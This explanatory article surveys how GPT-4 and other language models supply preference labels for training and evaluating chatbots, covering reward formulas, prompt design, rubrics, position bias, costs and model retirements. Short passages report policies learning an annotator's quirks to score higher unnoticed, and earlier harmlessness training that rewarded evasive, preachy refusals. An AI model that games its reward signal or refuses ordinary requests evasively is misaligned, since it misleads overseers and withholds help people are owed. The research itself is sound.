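# Using GPT-4 and other AI models to label preferences in place of people, and checking the labels against human judgement

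## What preference labels are and why AI models began to supply them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect thousands of these labels to train new models and compare finished ones. At first, paid people supplied nearly all of them. Since 2022, many have come from other language models, often OpenAI's GPT-4, and researchers have had to work out how closely these labels match what people would have chosen. A language model used this way is called an AI annotator, though papers also call it a labeler or an LLM judge.

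*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project that simulates human raters with language models, uses the instruction "Tell me something about Alpacas" as an example. Suppose a model writes two answers. The first says accurately, in one sentence, that alpacas are South American relatives of the camel and that farmers keep them for their fleece. The second is longer and livelier, with details about diet and humming, but it falsely says that people ride them. A rater who catches the mistake picks the first answer. The stored record consists of the instruction, both answers and a single digit, 0 for the first or 1 for the second. It doesn't include the rater's reason or how close the call was. An AI annotator can supply a finer label, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, if the developer uses the probability the model assigns to each choice.

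### Training and comparison

Before training a model with preference labels, developers train it on example instructions and answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then have the model write two answers to each of many instructions, collect a label for each pair, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

When researchers compare finished systems, they don't use the labels to change the models. Two systems answer the same instructions, and the annotator picks the better answer each time. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Dubois and colleagues compared each system with the same older OpenAI model, Davinci003, on 805 instructions. A system that won 443 of the 805 comparisons would have a win rate of 55%, and a rate of 50% would mean that the two systems did equally well.

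In training, a bad preference label pushes the model slightly the wrong way, and a consistent bias in the labels pushes it the same way thousands of times. When labels are used to compare systems, a bad one misleads whoever has to choose between the systems. Using one AI annotator for both jobs is worse, because the model learns the annotator's quirks and then scores higher for them, so nobody notices the problem. Dubois and colleagues used one labelling routine for both, but they checked the outcome against human raters.

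### How a label becomes a reward

A label compares two answers, but reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, needs a number for each single answer. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Give every answer a hidden score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then:

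P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two.

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output one such score instead of text. For the alpaca pair, it scores both answers, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the first answer wins. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the scores start out equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13. Training lowers the loss, so each step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. After training on enough pairs, the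 reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

Reward models can be fitted in the same way to graded labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Training on such a label stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores at about 0.4 points, where the formula gives 60%. They note that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another. The reward model also learns the annotator's systematic mistakes.

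The reward model then takes the place of the rater. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the labels came from people and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if they came from an AI annotator, but the other steps can be the same.

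Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It takes the score from the policy's own probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from the starting model. The full derivation has another term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Using these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to train the policy directly on the labels. Each training step raises p/p₀ for the winner relative to the loser.

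When RLHF, RLAIF and DPO use this formula, they assume that each answer has one score, the same for every rater. Suppose half of all raters prefer the short accurate answer about alpacas and half prefer the lively one. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then zero, the same as for two equally good answers, so the scores don't show that raters disagree.

### Cost, speed and disagreement

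Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk at a median of $21 an hour. Labels for 10,000 pairs cost $3,000, or $300 per thousand, and evaluating each further model cost another $242. Their AI annotators labelled a thousand pairs for $6, which is fifty times cheaper. The figure in the abstract is 45 times, which is also the ratio for a whole experiment ($3,150 with people, $70 with AI annotators). Using AI also cut the work from days to hours. A year later, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was over ten times cheaper than human annotation.

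Such figures date quickly because they depend on the price of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists a price of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. If each comparison takes 1,000 tokens of input and a 300-token written explanation, a thousand comparisons cost $48 with GPT-4. At the August 2026 prices on the *OpenAI* page of ChangeRadar, a third-party price tracker, the small model GPT-5.4 mini would do the same for about $2.10, though a model that reasons at length before it answers would cost more. AlpacaFarm's $6 was far below $48 at least partly because AlpacaFarm put several comparisons into each query and spread the work over several OpenAI models.

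People also disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. To label preferences for AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 candidates and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' own answers on more than 70% of 25 questions. A single model with a fixed prompt looks more consistent, which is attractive, but it can still be consistently wrong. Consistency was also a problem for AlpacaFarm because the team wanted to imitate a group of human annotators, so they used 13 differently configured model annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random.

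### From harmlessness labels to GPT-4

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot with a reward model that combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for harmlessness, as part of a method they called Constitutional AI. Lee and colleagues credit them with the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but note that the 2022 work did not directly compare human and AI feedback. Lee's team made that comparison at Google, using the company's PaLM 2 models as annotators.

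Most university groups had no such models of their own, but they could pay to use GPT-4 as a strong annotator through its API, which lets software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and opened it to all paying API customers that July. In AlpacaFarm, a typical example, Stanford researchers prompted GPT-4 for judgements that they would otherwise have bought from crowd workers. GPT-4 became the usual annotator in open research, so a good deal of the published evidence on AI labels concerns a model that the public can no longer use.

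### GPT-4's retirement

OpenAI sold GPT-4 as dated snapshots, fixed versions that let customers keep a model's behaviour consistent. The shutdown dates below come from the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and its November update.

| Model | Shutdown date | OpenAI's suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 26 March 2026 | GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot; GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
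| GPT-5; o3 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

*Fim de uma era*, a Brazilian news report (Batista, 2026), confirmed that the October shutdown went ahead. Anyone who took OpenAI's advice in March and moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 now has to move again, less than ten months later. OpenAI gave three months' warning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six.

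Labelling code that called GPT-4 therefore has to run on one of these successors, another company's model, or an open-weight model, which a research group can download and keep. OpenAI's suggestions are for API customers in general and include no data on whether GPT-5.6 Sol would pick the same winners as GPT-4. Batista warns that a replacement may well behave differently.

After a model is shut down, anyone who has its labels can still train on them or recount how often they agree with human choices. But outsiders can no longer query the model. They can't check whether a reworded prompt would have changed a 2023 result, and they can't fairly add a 2026 system to a 2023 table of win rates, because a different model would have to judge it. The practical remedy is to have the new model label the old pairs and count how often it matches the stored GPT-4 labels. Ideally, the pairs also have human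 labels, so that a mismatch can be traced to one model or the other. This works only if the original team kept its pairs and prompts, and not just the final percentages.

A crowd of raters from 2023 is just as hard to reassemble, but repeatability was supposed to be an advantage of AI models. Dubois and colleagues marked their simulated feedback as reproducible and human feedback as not. GPT-4 still exists, so a rerun is possible if OpenAI agrees to it. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to keep its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a hard drive for historians, and OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

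OpenAI also set 23 October as the end date for GPT-4 versions that customers had fine-tuned, so any group that had tuned one into a specialised annotator lost it. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the company's reasons as better reliability and simpler model selection. One developer replied that many users had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" on their tuned models and that the reasons were not good enough.

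### Terms on competing models

OpenAI's terms may also restrict training on labels from its models. In terms dated 14 March 2023, the day of GPT-4's release, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual ChatGPT accounts, contain nearly the same ban on using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The same list prohibits automated extraction of output, so users may not collect labels with a script through a personal account.

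Large labelling runs normally go through the API, which has a separate business agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they do not distribute them or make them commercially available to others, and they may tune OpenAI's own models through its paid services. A copy of the agreement for US government buyers words the ban identically. The standard business terms are now dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives such contracts, so a team planning a labelling run should check the clause in the version it has accepted.

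A preference label from the API is "output" under this agreement. On a natural reading of the 2025 wording, a reward model that stays in-house could count as a permitted classifier. The policy is harder to justify because it generates text, and if it competes with OpenAI's products, OpenAI's output indirectly helped to develop it. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate classifier. The agreement doesn't define "compete", so it is debatable whether the ban covers a small research model from a university. Labels used only to compare finished systems are probably safer, though a team that uses the resulting win rates to choose its next training recipe is arguably using the labels to develop a model too.

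## Writing human criteria into the prompt

An AI annotator's choice between answers depends partly on how its prompt defines "better". If the prompt doesn't define it, the model relies on preferences from its training, which may differ from those of the people it replaces.

### The parts of a prompt

Lee and colleagues assembled their prompts from four parts: a preamble with the instructions, optional worked examples, the item to label, and an ending that leads into the verdict. The criteria go in the preamble. For two answers about alpacas, a prompt might run:

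> You will see a question and two answers. Decide which answer serves the reader better.
>
> A false statement counts for more than dull writing. Ignore length unless an answer omits something the reader needs.
>
> Question: Tell me something about alpacas.
>
> Answer 1: Alpacas are South American relatives of the camel, and farmers keep them for their fleece.
>
> Answer 2: Alpacas are charming animals that graze all day, hum to one another and carry riders across the Andes.
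>
> Better answer (1 or 2):

The second paragraph contains the criteria. It ranks accuracy above liveliness, and raters of this pair would probably disagree about that ranking. Someone who cares more about entertainment would write different criteria and might get the opposite label from the same model. The developer can add worked examples just before the question, each with its own question, pair of answers and correct label. The last line ends where the label belongs, so the model's next token should be 1 or 2.

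Developers can also have the model reason before it decides, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Lee's team did this with two queries. In the first, they replaced the prompt's ending with a request to explain which response was better. In the second, they added that explanation to the original prompt, restored the ending and got the model's choice.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) states its criteria for harmlessness in 16 short principles. The team started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had written the rest. First, a model criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the team fine-tuned a chatbot on the rewrites. This chatbot then wrote two responses to each prompt, and another language model, the feedback model, compared them.

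For each pair of responses, the team wrote a multiple-choice question consisting of the conversation, one of the 16 principles drawn at random, the two responses as options A and B, and the words "The answer is:", in that order. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt began with a few worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle.

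In this version, Bai and colleagues computed the probabilities that the feedback model would continue with A or with B, without needing it to write anything, and scaled them to add up to one. If the raw probabilities were 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the labels would be 0.75 and 0.25. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1, probably because the model's probabilities were a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

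Each pair was labelled under a single principle, so the principles are combined only when the reward model is trained on all the pairs. Bai and colleagues report that mixing principles made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle for every label, but they judged this by inspection and give no figure. The reward model's training data also included 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

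The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting. They switched to a feedback model they had already trained to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning, and started it off with "Let's think step-by-step". On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, reasoning clearly improved the accuracy of the larger models. Averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly more.

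But the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, and the model then gave that option a probability close to 1. A policy trained on these labels drifted towards extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, first to 20–80%, which helped slightly, and then to 40–60%, which helped more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label pushes the two scores about 4.6 points apart, while a 60% label pushes them only 0.4 apart. Since nearly all the raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped ones must have been 40% or 60%, which preserved which response won but almost no information about how clearly it won.

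Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way. When some trained models were preachy or accusatory, the team reworded principles to discourage that tone and saw an improvement, again by inspection. Similarly, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers in earlier work to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the 2022 evaluation, the company told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

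### UltraFeedback

People want more from a chatbot than harmlessness. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set out to use GPT-4 to label responses to ordinary requests of every kind. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each, which produced 255,864 completions. GPT-4 then scored the completions instead of choosing between them.

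The team used four devices to keep the scores consistent:

- GPT-4 scored four aspects separately: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response admits what it doesn't know) and helpfulness.
- For each aspect, the prompt described what every score from 1 to 5 meant.
- All four completions of an instruction appeared in the same prompt, so that GPT-4 could score them against one another.
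- GPT-4 had to write a rationale for each score.

Cui and colleagues averaged the scores for the four aspects to get a single score for each completion. This gives the aspects equal weight, which is a choice about values. Suppose the short alpaca answer scores 4 for instruction-following, 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, while the lively one scores 5, 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4.25, even though the lively answer makes a false claim about riding. A developer who thinks truth should come first has to give truthfulness more weight.

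Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each completion one overall score, showing it only one completion at a time. They trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same human-labelled datasets to both. On WebGPT, a set of human preferences that neither model was trained on, the first predicted 65.2% of the choices and the second 62.0%. On three other datasets, the two were within a percentage point of each other. The WebGPT gap may come from scoring aspects separately or from scoring four completions side by side. The experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate the two effects.

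### Problems with a correct answer

Criteria don't help much if the annotator can't tell whether an answer meets them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found this in *HRLAIF*, a study at Tencent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, as the annotator. Their basic prompt required the model to compare the two responses carefully before scoring them. Human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category and found that the labels were right for 78% of open questions, but only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, which is about chance. The model tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers, even when they were wrong.

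Li and colleagues suggest two causes. The model couldn't solve every problem itself, and a single prompt required it to solve the problem, check both responses and score them, which was too much at once. They split the work into three stages:

1. The model extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against a standard answer, which comes from the dataset or from a person.
2. Every correct response beats every wrong one. Two wrong responses tie, and the reward model learns nothing from that pair.
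3. The model compares the correct responses with one another, looking at each step of the reasoning.

Accuracy rose to 82% for multiple-choice questions and 80% for maths, while the cost of labelling nine responses to a prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Part of the gain may come from leaving ties out of the accuracy figures, because the new method turns every pair of wrong answers into a tie and so removes the hardest pairs. The method also requires a standard answer. For reasoning tasks, reading comprehension and summaries, Li and colleagues kept the basic prompt, and accuracy stayed at 57%.

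### How much the wording matters

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of a prompt separately, using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples for each of three tasks. Their base preamble essentially asked only which response was better, while the detailed one resembled the instructions that human raters get. The table shows how often the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same response as the human rater.

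| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

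With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so many of the differences mean little. Detailed criteria and reasoning together gained 1.9 points on summaries. For helpfulness, the base prompt with reasoning did best, and detailed criteria didn't help. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, by 2.7 points according to the paper's table (1.7 in its text).

The fall to 69.8% with eight examples is the largest effect in the table. Lee and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the prompt had become too long for the model to process in full. They also tried ten different single examples for summaries, and none produced higher agreement than the prompt without examples. They guess that the model could already handle the task and that the examples interfered. The choice of model affected agreement far more than most changes in wording did. With PaLM 2's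 smallest version, agreement on summaries dropped from 78.0% to 62.7%.

There is decent but inconsistent evidence that models label better when they reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning first helped the larger models in Bai's tests and improved Lee's base prompt on all three tasks. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts gave Bai's team a small gain but lowered agreement in Lee's experiments. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried six prompts on HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians judged whether medical chatbot responses met written criteria. The official HealthBench prompt, which requires an explanation first, produced the labels that matched the physicians' judgements least well. That prompt also differed from the others in other ways, so the result doesn't show that reasoning lowered agreement.

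### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with score levels like UltraFeedback's. A checklist breaks the criteria into yes-or-no questions. *AutoChecklist* (2026) presents a toolkit for generating checklists and separates those written for one input from those shared across a whole dataset. A shared item might be "Is the answer accurate?", and an item written for the alpaca question might be "Does the answer say why farmers keep alpacas?"

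In tests, item-specific checklists have improved AI judgements only in some cases. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists by six methods and tested them with eight annotator models. Each model first judged every item ten times without a checklist, and the researchers added one only where the ten verdicts were inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and method when the models chose between two responses, but in none when they scored single responses from 1 to 5. No method of writing the checklist was best throughout, but having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models in the pairwise test.

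Models can be quite reliable on narrow questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open-weight model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, who presumably understood the rubric better than most raters would.

Agreement on each rubric item doesn't guarantee that the items together reflect what people prefer. *PReMISE* (2026) therefore selects items by how well they explain human preference data. Averaged over four sources of rubrics, three models and two prompt templates, this raised the AI annotators' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, so they still got almost a third of the preferences wrong.

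*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), which covers essay scoring and instruction-following, reports that representative examples and added context raised agreement with people, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. The benefit from examples is hard to reconcile with Lee's results. Examples may have helped here because an essay grade depends on where the boundary between two scores lies, which an example can show better than a description. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), which compares model and expert answers to each item of a checklist for medical studies, also found problems with complex criteria. Conditional items, which apply only if something else is true, were one source of disagreement, and the remedy was to simplify them.

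Models also respond to features of a rubric that shouldn't matter. If 5 means excellent and 1 means poor, a developer can reverse the numbers, keep every description, and convert the scores back afterwards, which shouldn't change the results. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports this test for 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Scores were never more consistent under reversal than when the original prompt was repeated, and no model was fully immune to the change. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that reordering or paraphrasing the criteria can also shift scores, although they moved less after the researchers converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the score distribution.

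*Autorubric* (2026) notes that AI annotators bunch their scores at the ends of a graded scale, and suggests coarser scales as a partial remedy. This bunching matters for anyone who derives preference labels from scores, because two good answers that both get a 5 produce a tie.

### Criteria that change during grading

All these methods assume that people know their criteria before they write them down. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners try to write theirs. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, used GPT-4 to suggest criteria for a task and write candidate tests for each one. The user edited the criteria and marked sample outputs good or bad, and the tool kept the tests that best matched those marks. Most participants worked on the same task, in which a model extracted the names of well-known entities from tweets.

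The participants kept changing their minds about what counted as a good output, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

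The same words also meant different things to different people. All nine had a rule against hashtags in the output. One took it to mean that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same test, a search for the hashtag character, which suited only the second person.

The study was small and its sessions were short, so longer practice might have settled some of the criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because raters changed their criteria in response to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model produces new outputs. They compare this process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find common mistakes. If they are right, a developer should read a batch of responses before writing the rubric and have people regrade the early items once the criteria have changed. Otherwise, some of the human labels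 used to check the AI annotator will reflect a standard the raters have since dropped.

Letting a person choose the criteria helped catch more bad outputs in one of two trials. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that picks criteria without human input. For product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four tests, while SPADE caught 49% with nine, and both had the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both caught 33%, though EvalGen needed fewer tests.

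### Inferring criteria from existing labels

Since people find it hard to state their criteria, a developer can try to infer them from choices people have already made. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this in five steps. A language model looks at each labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering program groups similar proposals, and the method keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs. The last step discards principles that rarely apply or don't help predict the labels, and the best few become the constitution for an AI annotator.

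To test the method, Findeis and colleagues derived a constitution, or list of written principles, from 65 human-labelled pairs and tried it on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well with the constitution as with a standard prompt. The team then flipped every label, so that the worse response counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched 27% of the flipped labels with the standard prompt and 66% with a constitution derived from the flipped data. This difference of nearly forty points compares with about two points from changes in wording in Lee's experiments. The likely reason is that Lee's criteria mostly described how the model already labelled pairs, while the flipped ones contradicted it. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so an annotator also has to be capable enough to follow criteria that contradict its default labelling.

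The method can also reveal habits that no rater would put in a rubric. On two large sets of human preferences, a rule to choose the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices to which it applied. A rule favouring numbered lists predicted between 62% and 73% across three datasets, though it applied to fewer pairs. An AI annotator will reproduce these biases if a developer copies the rules into its prompt. Removing the rules will make the annotator match the human labels less often, but its labels may well be better.

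Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can fit the labels even if nobody used it to choose, and that several different constitutions may fit equally well. The principles also depend on whose labels are used. The method produced different constitutions for two groups of people born in different regions. One favoured concise answers and the other often favoured more detail, and neither worked well for the other group.

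A developer can give the model a person to imitate instead of a list of principles. In *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 predicted which responses each of 50 famous people would prefer. Human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time, but they were also guessing what these people would prefer. When GPT-4 had to infer someone's background and preferences from sample choices, without the name, its description shared only slightly more words with that person's profile than with a random person's.

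### What wording can and cannot fix

Changing the prompt's wording can correct a model that labels too leniently. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with three human experts, all given the same instructions, in judging whether 43 suggested improvements to websites were useful. The model approved 43% of the suggestions that the experts had rejected. The team then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be very harsh and to approve a suggestion only if three human annotators would all agree. Kappa between the model and the majority of the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

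With 43 items, that is a change of about two verdicts. The team also appears to have written the instruction after seeing the model's errors on those same items, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. Switching to the newer GPT-5.5 raised kappa further, to 0.59. The experts reached a kappa of 0.72 with one another, but only after discussing their disagreements.

Clearer wording can also make models agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim had five models apply the same rubrics and found the clauses on which they disagreed most. One of the five then rewrote those clauses without access to human labels. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, rose by 0.069 from 0.577, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely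 changed alpha, yet agreement with the experts came out slightly higher. A team without human labels would have seen only that the models agreed more and concluded that the rubric was better.

Some criteria are hard to put into words because they depend on taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

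*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted the AI annotator's decision better than chance from the rubric text, without seeing the response. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it does mean that the same responses may pass at different rates under two rubrics with the same intent.

A criterion can't supply a fact the model lacks. The line about false statements in the alpaca prompt works only if the model knows that people don't ride alpacas. Li's team avoided this problem in maths by putting the correct answer in the prompt, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with one.

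## Turning the model's answer into a label, and the biases that enter

A language model returns a probability for every token that could come next, or text that a program has to interpret. The way a developer converts this output into a preference label affects how much information the label keeps and how many of the model's biases it reflects.

### Reading the probabilities

The alpaca prompt in the previous section ends with "Better answer (1 or 2):". Suppose the model gives the token "1" a probability of 0.63 and the token "2" a probability of 0.27. The remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that aren't valid answers, such as "Both". As in Constitutional AI, the two valid probabilities have to be scaled to add up to one. Lee and colleagues did this by applying the softmax function to their logarithms:

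label for answer 1 = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", which are −0.46 and −1.31 in this example. Exponentiating them gives probabilities of 0.63 and 0.27, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.7 for answer 1 and 0.3 for answer 2. The calculation ignores invalid tokens, which can hide a faulty prompt. If invalid tokens had 90% of the probability, the formula would still produce a normal-looking label from the remaining 10%, so the original total probability of the two valid tokens is worth recording.

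The result is a soft label. Rounding it to 1 and 0 makes a hard label, which is simpler to store but loses the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% one. Lee's team rounded their soft labels only to count how often the labels matched human choices.

Soft labels help only if the model's confidence is roughly right. Suppose a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 0.95, but people agree with only 75% of those choices. The reward model then learns a score gap of 2.9 points, although a gap of 1.1 would fit the human choices. Bai's team clamped their probabilities because of this kind of overconfidence.

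### Written verdicts and single scores

Many companies don't let customers see token probabilities. For this reason, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who compared 21 AI annotators in *Reliability without Validity*, couldn't analyze the models' confidence. When probabilities aren't available, the developer has the model write its verdict, often in a fixed format such as JSON, and a program extracts the answer.

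A label can't always be extracted from a model's answer. A model that reasons at length may reach its output limit before giving a verdict, which is one reason Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models don't commit to an answer. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between products. GPT-3.5 made no clear choice in 53 of its 79 answers, compared with 1 of 80 for GPT-4. Discarding such answers can distort the data if the model fails to choose mainly when the options are close.

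A written verdict is a hard label. The developer can get a soft label by sampling several verdicts and counting them. If seven out of ten are for answer 1, the label is 0.7, but the standard error is about 0.14, so ten samples are too few to reliably distinguish a clear preference from an even split.

The developer can also have the model score each response alone, as Cui's team did for their overall scores, and store the higher-scoring response as the winner. Scoring four responses takes four queries, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve. The drawback is that bunched scores produce many ties. Lee and colleagues got finer scores by using the probability of every possible score instead of only the likeliest:

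s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the model gives one alpaca answer a 50% chance of a 7, a 40% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. Its weighted score is 7.6. If the other answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, its weighted score is 7.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the first answer has the higher weighted score. Lee's team rescaled these weighted scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them directly as rewards in some experiments.

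Scoring one response at a time removes any effect of response order, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* describes a remedy.

For a five-point scale, this 2026 paper has the model score each response ten times, with the options reordered so that every score appears equally often in every position, and combines the results.

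### Position bias

Many models favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Suppose the model gives the accurate alpaca answer a probability of 0.7 when it comes first. The developer swaps the answers and asks again. The accurate answer is now number 2, and the model gives the token "2" a probability of only 0.4, so the two queries give different winners. Lee and colleagues average the two results, which here gives (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. The accurate answer still wins, but under the Bradley-Terry formula this label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2 points, compared with 0.85 for the first query alone.

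Averaging works because the favoured position helps a response in one query and hurts it in the other. If position shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) by the same amount each time, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities corrects the bias exactly. In this example that gives 0.555, which is almost the same as averaging the probabilities. The difference is larger when one probability is extreme. With 0.99 and 0.4, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 and averaging the log-odds gives 0.89.

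Lee's team showed each model the same pairs of responses in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times, thereby choosing a different response. The largest version of PaLM 2 did this on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always picked the first response shown, and the two smaller ones nearly always picked the second.

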